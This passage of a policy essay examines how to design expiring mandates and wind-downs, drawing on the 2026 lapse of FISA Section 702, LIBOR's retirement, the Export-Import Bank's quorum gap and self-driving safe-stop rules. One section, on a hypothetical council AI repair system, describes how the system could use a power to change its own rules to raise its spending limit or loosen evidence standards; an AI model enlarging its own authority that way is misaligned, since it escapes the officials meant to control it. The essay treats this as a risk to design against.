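Congress made the opposite mistake in 2008, when it added Title VII to FISA with one repeal date for the whole title. The best-known part, section 702, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with American companies' help, under yearly court approval rather than a separate order for each target. The argument over renewal was about section 702, especially whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' messages.

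Title VII lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection under section 702 continued because the court's latest yearly approval was still in force, but sections 703 to 705 lapsed. Sections 703 and 704 governed surveillance of "US persons" (broadly, citizens and permanent residents) who were abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that section 703 applied to collection inside the United States and section 704 to collection elsewhere. Both required a court order for each individual target. Section 705 covered applications that combined the two.

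These sections gave the government the power to watch an American overseas lawfully, but they also protected Americans. Before Title VII, FISA did not regulate surveillance of Americans on foreign soil, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the FISA Amendments Act*. For new surveillance conducted abroad, the lapse removed FISA's requirement to persuade a judge first, though the Constitution and the executive branch's own rules still apply there.

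The loss of the court-order requirements has attracted little attention. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) mentions the other sections only to note that they were repealed too. Congress could have avoided the problem by giving section 702 its own repeal date and leaving those requirements in place. Instead, a member who wants section 702 to end but values the protection for Americans abroad has a reason to vote for renewing both. Tying a safeguard to a power gives the deciding body more to lose from a lapse, which strengthens the power's supporters.

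### Objections

Holders of a mandate often argue that its powers are useless without each other, and sometimes they are right, as what remains of the roving wiretap law shows. Powers that do depend on each other should share one expiry date, but the group should be as small as the facts allow. Because holders benefit from making the mandate look indivisible, they should have to show where an ordinary case would fail if one power were missing.

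Legislators can also weaken separate deadlines by gathering many small ones into one large bill. They did this repeatedly with the three PATRIOT Act powers, and some want to do it again with section 702. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports an effort to renew section 702 through the annual defence authorisation bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform it, takes over. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), it was still unsettled on 18 November whether the bill would include the renewal. Attaching a renewal to a bill that has to pass protects a minor power, because voting against the renewal then means voting against the whole bill.

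Packaging a power's renewal with other measures can also make the power lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames the June lapse on President Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill that he could not pass.

A founding law can require a separate vote on each power, but this is only a partial remedy because a legislature can usually override its own earlier rules. The requirement may work better when a council or agency grants the authority under a law it cannot change. Having fewer expiry dates also helps, because two or three serious decisions are harder to hide than fifteen small ones.

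The best-supported objection to separate expiry dates is that uncontroversial powers become permanent and only disputed ones face review. In 2006, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen expiring PATRIOT Act provisions permanent. This is defensible because Congress has limited time for scrutiny and used it on section 215, which later proved to be the most controversial of the powers. But a power can seem harmless only because nobody has yet found a harmful use for it. Giving uncontroversial powers a long term, perhaps ten years, would keep them open to review with little extra work.

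### An AI system with five powers

Suppose the council's repair system is allowed to read inspection reports, recommend repairs, decide which ones go ahead, spend money on them and change its own rules. The method might give these powers the following expiry dates. The lengths are illustrative, but the order follows from the rankings.

| Power | If it alone lapses | First end date |
|---|---|---|
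| Change its own rules | Officials make all changes | 6 months |
| Spend | Officials release each payment | 1 year |
| Decide | Officials choose from its recommendations | 2 years |
| Recommend | Officials draw up the repair list; the system stops deciding too | 4 years |
| Read | The system cannot recommend or decide | With the last power that needs it |

A system's power to change its own rules should expire first because the system can use it to enlarge all its other powers. It might raise its own spending limit, for example, or lower the standard of evidence for closing a road. This power is also the easiest to do without, since the system can keep working under rules that only officials can amend. From the start, the system should be unable to edit its end dates, spending ceiling or audit requirements.

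The council must also decide what happens to changes the system has already made to the rules. If they survive the lapse, the system keeps any powers it has given itself. A better default is to return to the last version an official approved, much as FISA went back to its 2001 wording. Officials would need to review the rules regularly, or that version will be too outdated to use.

The power to spend can lapse without much disruption as long as someone has time to sign the payments. The power to read files is less dangerous, but it should end once it is no longer needed, because a system that can still open the city's files after losing every other power is a privacy risk with no benefit. The records of what the system read, decided and paid should outlast all five powers, as should the right to challenge a past decision.

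New abilities also need end dates. If a software update lets the system negotiate prices with contractors, the four-year term for recommendations should not cover that power. The mandate can require a separate approval and end date for any power not on its list.

Deciding is the hardest of the five powers to take back, because officials who are supposed to choose from the system's recommendations may approve every one in a few seconds, leaving the system to decide as before. The council can watch for this by recording how often officials reject a recommendation and how long they spend on each one, though a low rejection rate might also mean that the recommendations are good. A stronger precaution is to have engineers plan some of the repairs without the system throughout the two years, so that people still know how to do it when the power expires.

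## Writing the wind-down period

Giving powers separate end dates limits how much stops on any one day, but each lapse still interrupts work in progress. When the council's repair system loses its power to decide on repairs, some contractors will be halfway through a job and some residents will be waiting for the result of an appeal. A wind-down period gives the holder of the expiring power time to finish or hand over that work, but not to start more.

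A savings clause does less than a wind-down period because it keeps existing matters valid but need not forbid new work, reduce the workload or make anyone prepare a replacement. The American surveillance power in Section 702 had only a savings clause when it lapsed in June 2026. The agencies were still collecting foreigners' messages in December, and politicians disagree about whether the power has meaningfully lapsed.

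### How Section 702 outlived its repeal

Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a yearly certification that set out the procedures for choosing targets, handling material about Americans, and searching what the agencies had collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court checked the procedures and could approve them for up to a year. The government then sent directives ordering phone and internet companies to help. The official estimate for 2025 is 349,823 targets, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

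Under the 2008 law that created Section 702, any "order, authorization, or directive" in force when the section lapses continues until its own expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service, the repealed rules still govern those documents and the court still supervises them. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027, as the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) pointed out shortly before the lapse. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that wants a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages, published the analysis to rebut claims that surveillance would "go dark" in June.

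### Starting the clock

Collection could continue for the extra nine months because the savings clause counts from the court's last approval rather than from the sunset. If the court had given its yearly approval in July 2025, collection would have ended within weeks of the lapse.

The court has tended to give its approval shortly before the deadline. In 2026 it did so five weeks before the original sunset of 20 April, according to Restore the Fourth's *Letting FISA 702 Lapse Will Not "Place Our National Security In Peril"*. Congress then moved the sunset to June with two short extensions. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) describes similar timing two years before. News outlets reported a one-year approval on 5 April 2024, and the law was due to expire on 19 April, so collection would have continued for almost another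 year if the law had lapsed then.

This may have happened without anyone planning it, since the government has to seek approval every year anyway. But a holder that can renew its permits shortly before a sunset can give itself the longest possible wind-down. A drafter can prevent this by measuring the wind-down from the sunset. The clause might say that every permit under the mandate ends on its own expiry date or six months after the sunset, whichever comes first.

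The wind-down period should also start automatically. If an official must first declare that the mandate has lapsed or approve a closing plan, any delay by that official extends the full mandate.

### Setting the length

The wind-down should last as long as it takes to replace the function or finish the existing work, whichever is longer. Suppose the council needs three months to hire engineers, four to train them and two for them to work alongside the system. The wind-down should then last nine months, even if contractors can finish the repairs already under way in five.

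The council can shorten the wind-down by preparing earlier. If it hires and trains the engineers before the sunset, only the two months of joint working remain afterwards, so the wind-down needs to last only the five months it takes to finish the open repairs. But if the council renews the mandate, it will have paid for engineers it may not need. Some preparation takes little work, such as listing the open work and writing job descriptions, and the mandate can require the holder to do it six months before the sunset.

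It is safer to end the wind-down when the replacement is ready or on a fixed date, whichever is earlier, than to let it run until the replacement is ready. Without a time limit, whoever is slow to build the replacement also prolongs the old mandate. Ministers kept four powers under the Coronavirus Act in force until new laws took over, but each extension could last no more than six months.

Section 702 is a harder case because the authority that replaces it is much narrower. Once the certifications expire, the government will generally have to apply to the court separately for each target. Each application must identify or describe the target, and the court must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Attorney General alone can approve an exception for some communications used only by foreign powers.

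In 2025 the court received 257 applications for surveillance or physical searches of this kind, according to the Justice Department. It refused three in full and 15 in part, and modified 82. If one in a hundred of the 2025 targets needed a separate application, the court would receive about 3,500, almost fourteen times the 2025 total. Many targets would presumably fail the legal test however much time the government had, because Section 702 never required the court to find that they were agents of a foreign power.

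So no wind-down could move all this surveillance to individual orders. In nine months, the agencies can choose the targets that matter most and find another lawful way to watch them. Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the intelligence and judiciary committees, asked for roughly that in a letter to the National Security Advisor, Marco Rubio, on 5 June, a week before the lapse. They urged the administration to identify the targets on which it might lose valuable information and to work out alternative methods (Cotton and Grassley, 2026). A drafter could legally require such a list well before the sunset, so that the deciding body can use it to judge how much harm a lapse would do.

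### Stopping new work

The savings clause for the lapsed PATRIOT Act powers covered investigations that had begun before the sunset, whereas the one for Section 702 covers the court's approval of a whole programme. Because the court approves procedures rather than individual targets, the agencies can apparently keep choosing new targets until the certifications expire. An agency could first target a foreigner in January 2027, for example, under the same rules as before the June lapse.

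The difference comes from what counts as existing work under each law. If the unit is a programme, a contract or a licence, almost anything the holder does after the sunset will count as a continuation. A drafter should choose a smaller unit with a date, such as one repair, one claim or one surveillance target. The holder can then give an auditor a list of every item open on the day of the sunset, and anything not on the list counts as new.

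The holder may respond by opening as many items as it can just before the deadline. In the council's case, that could mean a hundred repair orders in the last week. To prevent this, the clause can limit protection to items opened at least 30 days before the sunset, with exceptions for emergencies. It should also define when a change to existing work counts as new work. Fixing a fault that a contractor discovers under the road is part of the original repair, but resurfacing the next street is not.

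If an AI system is banned from taking on new work during the wind-down, another person or system must handle new cases. If residents have no one to report a dangerous road to, for example, the council will soon lift the ban.

### Keeping other people's cooperation

The holder of a mandate often depends on others, who may decide that their obligations ended with it. The main legal argument about the Section 702 lapse was whether companies were still obliged to help the agencies, which cannot collect the messages without them.

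Supporters of renewal feared that the companies would stop complying. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said the courts had never tested the theory that collection could continue (The Washington Times, 2026). Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, said communications companies had told Congress in 2024 that they would need more than the court's approval to keep complying. They also wanted the law's protection against lawsuits, because customers can sue a company that hands over their communications improperly.

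The text of the law favours the other side. It keeps the directives in force and provides that the protection from liability "shall continue to apply to any directive". The court can order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. The Brennan Center adds that a company that breaks a valid directive faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, while one that obeys runs no legal risk.

There is also a precedent from 2008. After the forerunner of Section 702 had expired, Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under it. The surveillance court ruled that the old law's savings clause kept the directive in force and preserved the court's own jurisdiction, and it ordered Yahoo to comply. A higher court upheld the decision without discussing jurisdiction. The clause was worded slightly differently then, so Himes was right that no court had ruled on the present one. But the Brennan Center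 says Congress strengthened the wording after the Yahoo case.

Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), an NPR story, reported that advocates on all sides expected a company's challenge to fail but disagreed about how much harm a pause would do while the court decided. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center noted that the court has 30 days to resolve such a challenge and thought it would need much less. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, agreed that the lapse was not a "horrific risk", but thought it irresponsible for Congress to accept any risk it could have avoided.

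The companies' continuing duty is the best-drafted part of the Section 702 arrangement. A drafter can copy it by stating separately that the duty to help, the protection from liability, the penalty for refusing and the court's jurisdiction all last until the end of the wind-down. An AI mandate would need a similar term in the supplier's contract, with prices fixed in advance. Otherwise the supplier could charge much more for the last six months, when the council cannot switch to another supplier.

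### Tapering the work

If the holder carries its full workload until the last day of the wind-down, the replacement has to take on everything the next day. Section 702 has no taper, so the agencies may have as many targets on the last day of the certifications as they had in June.

Suppose the council wants to take a year to end the system's part in planning routine repairs. The system plans 1,000 repairs a month, and engineers will take over in four steps. Here are three possible schedules.

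| Repairs a month still with the system | Even | Slow start | Back-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the sunset | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After 3 months | 750 | 900 | 950 |
| After 6 months | 500 | 550 | 900 |
| After 9 months | 250 | 200 | 850 |
| After 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handed over on the last day | 250 | 200 | 850 |

The back-loaded schedule is technically gradual because it reduces the system's work every quarter, but it leaves 85 percent of the reduction to the last day. The slow start is probably the best of the three because it gives the engineers a light first quarter in which to learn and still keeps the final step small. A simple rule is to cap the last step at, say, a quarter of the original workload.

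A holder that picks which cases to hand over will tend to give up the easy ones first. Planning 500 pothole repairs might take the engineers 250 hours, while planning 20 bridge repairs takes 1,000. The council could move half of its cases in six months and still have nearly all of the difficult work ahead. It should measure each step in hours of work, or require each step to include some cases of every kind.

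During a taper, the council pays for two ways of doing the same job, and some cases will get lost between them. Some functions are also hard to divide. A city can hardly have an AI system control half the traffic lights at a junction while officials control the rest, though it can hand over one district at a time. Where no division makes sense, the council has to rely on practising the complete hand-over beforehand.

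If the taper goes badly, the deciding body may want to pause it. That seems reasonable as long as the holder cannot order the pause and the end date stays the same.

### Ending it and naming an heir

The holder usually decides when a case is complete, so a clause that protects pending cases "until they are completed" can extend its authority for years, even though the clause sounds fair to the people involved. The holder's staff may keep their jobs for as long as a case remains open, and even honest staff can prolong one, since a careful investigator can nearly always find another lead. A hard end date avoids the problem, provided that someone else takes over whatever is unfinished.

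The founding law should name that successor, because few bodies will volunteer to take on another agency's backlog after a lapse. The successor needs a budget, the legal power to decide the cases, and files that its staff can read. Providing readable files will be difficult if an AI system has recorded its reasons in a format that only its supplier can interpret. Deadlines for appeals should pause during the transfer so that nobody loses a right because of the delay.

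New permits must also not be able to extend the wind-down past its end date. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* lists a new application to the surveillance court as one possibility for March 2027. The Congressional Research Service, however, reads the law as ending the authority for programmatic surveillance when the existing approvals expire, unless Congress legislates. A sentence forbidding anyone to renew or replace a permit during the wind-down would have settled this question.

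An executive order could be another way around the end date. Cotton and Grassley asked Rubio to have one drafted "if necessary" to fill the gap in a lawful and constitutional manner, and President Trump told reporters on 12 June that he was considering it, according to California Insider. If a president could recreate the power that way, Congress would gain little by letting it lapse. But it would probably be hard for an order to replace the parts of the law that compel companies to help and protect them from lawsuits. In November the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director were still asking Congress to restore the law, which suggests they did not think an order would be enough. Drafters below the national level have more control over this. A council, for example, can forbid its own departments to use another authority to rebuild a power it has ended.

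The law should specify who may use the data the holder has already collected once the end date passes, for what purposes, and when they must delete it. Critics of Section 702 object most to the FBI searching stored material for Americans' messages, and a ban on new collection would not by itself stop those searches.

Finally, the public should be able to see which permits survive. In April, Cotton and Warner asked the government to publish the court's March decision within 15 days. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that by late September the administration had also missed a statutory deadline for declassifying it by almost two weeks. It was still secret in early December, so most of the public was following an argument about renewal without access to the decision that kept the programme running.

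### Whether Section 702 has really lapsed

Supporters of Section 702 think it is one of the most useful powers the agencies have. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Supporters credit it with helping to stop planned attacks on the New York subway in 2009 and a Taylor Swift concert in Austria in 2024. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, from the Senate Republican Leader's office, quotes a warning from General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that losing it would "increase risk to the Joint Force".

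Many critics accept that foreign surveillance is valuable but want a judge to approve searches for Americans' messages. Supporters can answer that such searches by the FBI fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and that Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval rules into law in 2024. Critics reply that the FBI still approves its own searches. The number of searches also rose in 2025, from 5,518 in 2024.

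In early June, negotiators from both parties had agreed on a three-year renewal of Section 702 without a warrant requirement. Cotton and Grassley believed it would have won nearly 70 votes in the Senate. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence, and Democrats withdrew their support. On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 votes to 218. In *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin*, Jeffries, Clark and colleagues (2026) called Section 702 "a critical foreign intelligence authority" but refused to renew it without significant reforms. They also objected to Pulte's appointment.

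The savings clause may have made this lapse bearable. Restore the Fourth, which campaigns against warrantless surveillance, complains that each earlier sunset ended in a rush to renew without reform. This time members could vote no without shutting down the programme the next day. The urgency then faded, partly because collection continued, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Critics also gained from the delay. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Himes now expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until the new Congress. The setter model would predict this result when the default is more tolerable.

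The other reading is that nothing has lapsed yet. The agencies kept their power and the companies their obligations, and by July Congress had moved on to other business. One Republican congressman told Roll Call that the programme was "sort of dark, it's not really dark". Warner, who had warned that companies might stop cooperating, told Fox News' *SEE IT* after the sunset that "there has not been a lapse", though he added that the cooperation could end at any point. If he was right, the June votes are weak evidence of whether Congress would ever let the collection itself stop. Pulte's appointment weakens that evidence further, because the lapse might not have happened without it.

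The second reading fits the summer better. By November, though, supporters were acting as if they had something to lose. Some hoped to renew the law through the annual defence bill, and Himes and Warner want a renewal this year. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and has never felt so close to winning them, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups asking congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. Congress had not restored the law by 4 December.

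If Congress does nothing, the lapse will take practical effect in March 2027. It would then pass the first half of the two-part test only if Congress could tolerate the much smaller programme of individual orders, and little in the nine months has suggested that it could. The end date has also mattered because it falls after a change of Congress, which a drafter can foresee. If a wind-down ends soon after an election, outgoing members have a reason to rush a renewal through, and incoming members may have only weeks to prepare for the end.

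### Signs that the cliff has only moved

A reviewer can check halfway through whether a wind-down is working. These are warning signs:

- The holder's workload is about the same as on the day of the sunset, or has fallen only because it has handed over the easy cases.
- The successor has no budget, no staff or no access to the files.
- The holder is still taking new cases, or signing contracts that run past the end date.
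- The holder earns as much as before and can do as much as before, so its supporters have lost nothing yet.
- Nobody can produce a list of what will stop on the last day and who will notice.
- The deciding body talks about the end date only as the next deadline for renewal.

The first sign alone may be harmless, for instance when the replacement takes months to build and the plan called for a late start. If the second sign is also present, the problem is serious, because the deciding body will reach the last day with the full function still running and nobody to take it over. The mandate should therefore require an outside auditor to report at the halfway point, while there is still time to hire people, move cases or decide which parts of the function to give up.

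## Specifying the reduced service that follows expiry

By the end of a wind-down, a successor has taken over the unfinished cases, but new cases keep arriving. The fallback mode has to handle those that cannot wait while the deciding body works out what to do next. Sometimes an older legal route can handle these cases, as individual court orders will when the last Section 702 approvals expire. More often no older route is still open, so the drafter has to design a fallback.

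### What to specify

The drafter starts with the harm the service must prevent. The council's repair system plans 1,000 repairs a month, but most could wait a year without anyone getting hurt. Suppose 150 of them are for defects that could injure someone, such as a deep hole in a cycle lane. The minimum service is to find those defects and make them safe within three days, even if that only means closing the lane. The clause should give the type of defect and the time limit, because a promise of "essential repairs" would leave people arguing about what is essential in the week when they have least time for it.

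The council then has to choose who or what will run the service. Its own engineers do not depend on the supplier, but they can handle only a limited number of cases and may be out of practice. Simpler software, such as a fixed formula that ranks defects by depth and traffic, can handle many cases and is easy to check, though it will misjudge unusual ones. A rival supplier might do the work nearly as well as the present system, but it will charge for standing by and adds little protection if both suppliers rent the same AI model. The council can also combine these options, with a formula sorting the reports and engineers deciding the serious ones. The present holder should run the fallback only if nobody else can, at a price fixed in the original contract.

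The fallback needs enough capacity for its busiest day. A few engineers can normally cover for a system that fails on a few streets, but after a lapse they receive every report in the city on the same morning, along with calls from residents asking what has happened.

The clause should also list what the fallback may not do. For the council, the list might include resurfacing whole streets and signing long contracts. Without such limits, staff under pressure will add one useful task after another until they have restored the old service without a vote.

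How long the fallback should last depends on whether the need for it will end. A fallback that serves only old contracts or pending cases can have a fixed end date, because the contracts mature and the cases close. Roads keep developing potholes, so if the council put an end date on its only way of finding the dangerous ones, it would cause a second abrupt loss of service. It should keep the minimum service until it has something better, and put the end date on any temporary help from the old supplier.

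The two-part test sets both a lower and an upper limit on the quality of the fallback. Here are three versions of the council's.

| Repairs a month | Who runs it | What the council would suffer | What the supplier would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Engineers | 100 dangerous defects left open each month | Its whole fee, but nobody expects a lapse |
| 200 | Engineers with a ranking formula | Rougher roads and more complaints | Its whole fee |
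| 900 | The present supplier | Very little | A tenth of its fee |

If the fallback allowed only 50 repairs, the council would have to renew on almost any terms. A fallback of 900 would in effect continue the full mandate, and the supplier would have little reason to offer better terms. A capacity of 200 covers the 150 dangerous defects and leaves some spare for a bad winter.

### How LIBOR ended

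LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of the interest rates at which a panel of large banks said they could borrow from one another. Its administrator published it daily for several currencies and lengths of loan, and each combination was a "setting". Lenders and borrowers worldwide wrote it into contracts, for example as interest of "three-month LIBOR plus 2 percent". A committee of banks and investors convened by the Federal Reserve estimated the contracts tied to the dollar rate alone at more than $200 trillion at the end of 2020, most of them derivatives.

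Ending LIBOR raised the same difficulty, although it was a private benchmark and not a grant of public authority. Some banks had rigged the rate, and the lending it was supposed to measure had largely stopped, so the panel of banks was often guessing. Yet if publication had simply stopped, nobody would have known how much interest millions of contracts required.

In July 2017, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced that it would not compel banks to contribute to LIBOR after 2021, which gave users more than four years to prepare. Many contracts already had fallback terms, but these were meant for interruptions of a day or two. A common clause reused the last published rate, which would have turned a floating-rate loan into a fixed-rate one for the rest of its term after LIBOR ended.

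The derivatives industry's association, ISDA, therefore wrote new fallback terms and put them in a protocol that firms could sign. Signing changed all of a firm's existing contracts with other signatories at once, without separate negotiations. Under these terms, a contract moves to a rate based on actual overnight lending, plus a fixed amount equal to the median difference between that rate and LIBOR over five earlier years. For three-month dollar LIBOR, that amount was about 0.26 percentage points. Neither side could expect to gain much from the switch, so neither had much reason to resist it.

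The only major delay was for the dollar. The panels for the other currencies stopped at the end of 2021 as planned, but regulators and the administrator let the main dollar settings run until June 2023 so that more old contracts could mature. In return, regulators told banks to stop writing new dollar LIBOR contracts by the end of 2021, with some exemptions. The extra eighteen months therefore reduced the number of contracts that depended on LIBOR. If banks had been free to keep writing new ones, they might have needed another delay in 2023.

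When the dollar panel closed, the FCA's *US dollar LIBOR panel has now ceased* reported that all the major clearing houses had converted their derivatives to the new rates. Most other derivatives were switching that day under ISDA's terms. That left loans and bonds whose parties had not agreed on a change, sometimes because a bond's terms required the consent of a large share of its holders. The FCA required the administrator to publish a "synthetic" LIBOR for these contracts, calculated by formula without banks' estimates. Baxter-Derrington's *Synthetic US dollar LIBOR to cease in September 2024* gives the dollar formula as a forward-looking form of the new overnight rate plus ISDA's fixed amount.

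The FCA allowed the synthetic dollar rate only in old contracts. It also cancelled the earlier exemptions for new use from 1 July 2023, according to FX News Group's *FCA announces decision on synthetic USD LIBOR*. The synthetic rates ended one after another, on dates listed in FX News Group's *FCA to require IBA to publish 3-month synthetic sterling LIBOR setting*.

| Last publication | Synthetic setting |
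|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Yen (three settings) |
| End of March 2023 | Sterling, 1-month and 6-month |
| End of March 2024 | Sterling, 3-month |
| 30 September 2024 | Dollar, 1-month, 3-month and 6-month |

The synthetic rate passes the two-part test fairly well. The FCA could allow the panel to end because old contracts still had a sensible rate. People who wanted LIBOR to continue lost it for all new business, and their number fell every month as contracts matured. The danger was that holders of old contracts would wait for another extension. The FCA repeatedly warned them against this, describing synthetic LIBOR as "only a temporary bridge" (quoted in The TRADE, *FCA confirms no chance of further Libor extension as September deadline approaches*). In September 2024 the regulator confirmed, in *Remaining synthetic US dollar LIBOR settings* (2024), that it would no longer use its powers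 to compel publication. The last settings stopped at the end of that month.

LIBOR's wind-down had advantages that a public service will seldom have. A substitute was ready and almost everyone accepted it, most users were companies with lawyers, and regulators could put pressure on the banks that wrote the contracts. It still took seven years from the first announcement. Its most useful lesson is to keep a good service for old users and offer none to new ones, because a fallback of that kind shrinks without anyone having to cut it.

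### The Export-Import Bank without a quorum

The Export-Import Bank of the United States helps foreign customers buy American goods by lending them money or guaranteeing and insuring other lenders' loans. From 2015 to 2019 it ran at a fraction of its normal size, though nobody had designed this reduced service.

The Export-Import Bank's charter lapsed on 1 July 2015, and three weeks later its board had too few members to take decisions. Congress renewed the charter that December, but without a quorum the board could not approve longer-term deals above $10 million, with few exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2019). The Senate did not confirm enough new members until 8 May 2019. For more than three years, the bank therefore had its full legal mandate but could use only the powers its staff could exercise without the board.

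In fiscal 2014, the last full year before the lapse, the bank approved 3,746 deals worth $20.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States (Ex-Im Bank)* (2018). In fiscal 2017 and 2018 it approved a little over $3 billion a year. The number of deals fell less sharply, since most of the bank's customers had always been small firms. Small firms' share of the money rose from 25 percent in 2014 to 66 percent in 2018, according to the 2019 edition of the same report. This rise mainly reflects the disappearance of large deals, rather than a shift toward those who needed the service most. In dollars, small firms received less than half as much as in 2014.

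Opponents of the bank could take some comfort from the fact that American exports did not collapse overall when it withdrew. In 2014 it estimated that it was supporting $27.5 billion of exports, a little over 1 percent of the national total, and many large buyers could evidently pay in some other way. Supporters could point to about $43 billion of deals waiting for the board in June 2018, roughly two years of normal business. Neil Bradley of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cited the bank's own report that it had made no long-term loans or guarantees in 2018, while China was running the world's largest system of export credit.

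Neither kind of evidence shows how much the United States needed the bank. Some sales in the application queue might have gone ahead without help, and some exporters may have given up without applying. Private credit was also cheap in those years. An export bank is most useful when commercial lenders pull back, as they did in 2008, so four good years are weak evidence of how much the bank would matter in a bad one. A drafter who wants to learn from a period of reduced service should decide beforehand what to measure, such as how many refused customers found a private lender and at what price.

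As a fallback, the arrangement passes the first half of the two-part test, because Congress tolerated it for nearly four years. It seems to pass the second half too, because large exporters lost a great deal. But their loss gave reformers little to bargain with, since Congress had already renewed the charter and the Senate could prolong the restriction by not confirming new board members. The reduced service had no end date and no agreed purpose. Congress later provided other procedures in case the board lost its quorum again, which suggests that most members did not want a repeat.

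Funding was another weakness. The bank normally covers its running costs from fees, but repayments exceeded new lending, and its outstanding commitments fell from $112 billion in 2014 to $56 billion in 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Its income also fell relative to its running costs (Congressional Research Service, 2019). A fallback funded by fees may run short of money just when it has to keep trained staff for a small number of cases, so it needs its own budget.

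### Coming to a safe stop

Designers of automated cars have to decide what happens when the system can no longer drive and the car has only seconds to respond. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) restates the definition as a condition to which a user or the system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not complete the trip. At level 3, a human driver has to be ready to take over, while at levels 4 and 5 the system must reach the condition without one.

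The right condition depends on the place and the fault. The British standards body BSI gives two examples in its definition of the term (*Minimal risk condition*). A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow shuttle in a city with a damaged laser sensor might halt immediately. A drafter faces a similar choice, because "stop and wait for a human" may be safe for a tax refund but dangerous for an ambulance service.

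*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, lays down the sequence in detail:

1. The system asks the driver to take over, and continues to drive in the meantime.
2. It must make the warning more insistent after four seconds at the latest.
3. If the driver has not responded, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no earlier than ten seconds after the first request. A severe failure allows it to start at once.
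4. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, generally by no more than 4 metres per second every second, to stop in the safest place it can reach.
5. It then switches itself off. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. At a steady 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 or so to stop, so the request would have to come at least 520 metres ahead. The date of a sunset is also known in advance, so the same calculation applies. If a fallback takes six months to set up, the work has to begin six months before that date, whether or not anyone expects a renewal.

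The regulation also directs designers to prevent the system from starting a lane change if it has already determined that it will have to hand over control partway through. Automatic driving cannot resume on its own, because the driver has to take deliberate steps to restart the system. An AI mandate could also require deliberate steps to restore an expired power, so that a technician who restores a server does not restore the power as well.

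The weak point of the minimal risk condition is its definition, which sets no minimum for how safe the stopping place must be. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has worked on the standard, has pressed for such a minimum for four years (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). He thinks a system that merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not stop arguably belongs at level 3. The gap remained in April 2026, when SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for new UN rules, noted that the draft did not define a stop in an unsafe place or require companies to report one.

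### When every car needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car would also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and wait for the answer.

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation rose so fast that a backlog formed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply. According to a later filing with the state regulator (Waymo, 2026), 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96 percent of the stops ended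 with the car driving on by itself. Requests began to far exceed the normal volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m.

The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) give a less favorable account. They list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and note that busy staff recorded only some of them. Most of the incidents occurred between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

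Such a backlog can outlast its cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that twenty assistants can each answer one request a minute and the fleet normally sends ten a minute. If a power cut raises that to thirty, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car joining the queue then will wait fifteen minutes. Even if requests then drop back to ten a minute, the assistants need another half hour to clear the queue. Stuck cars may also block others, which then need help too. Smith noticed this in the pictures from San Francisco and suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would.

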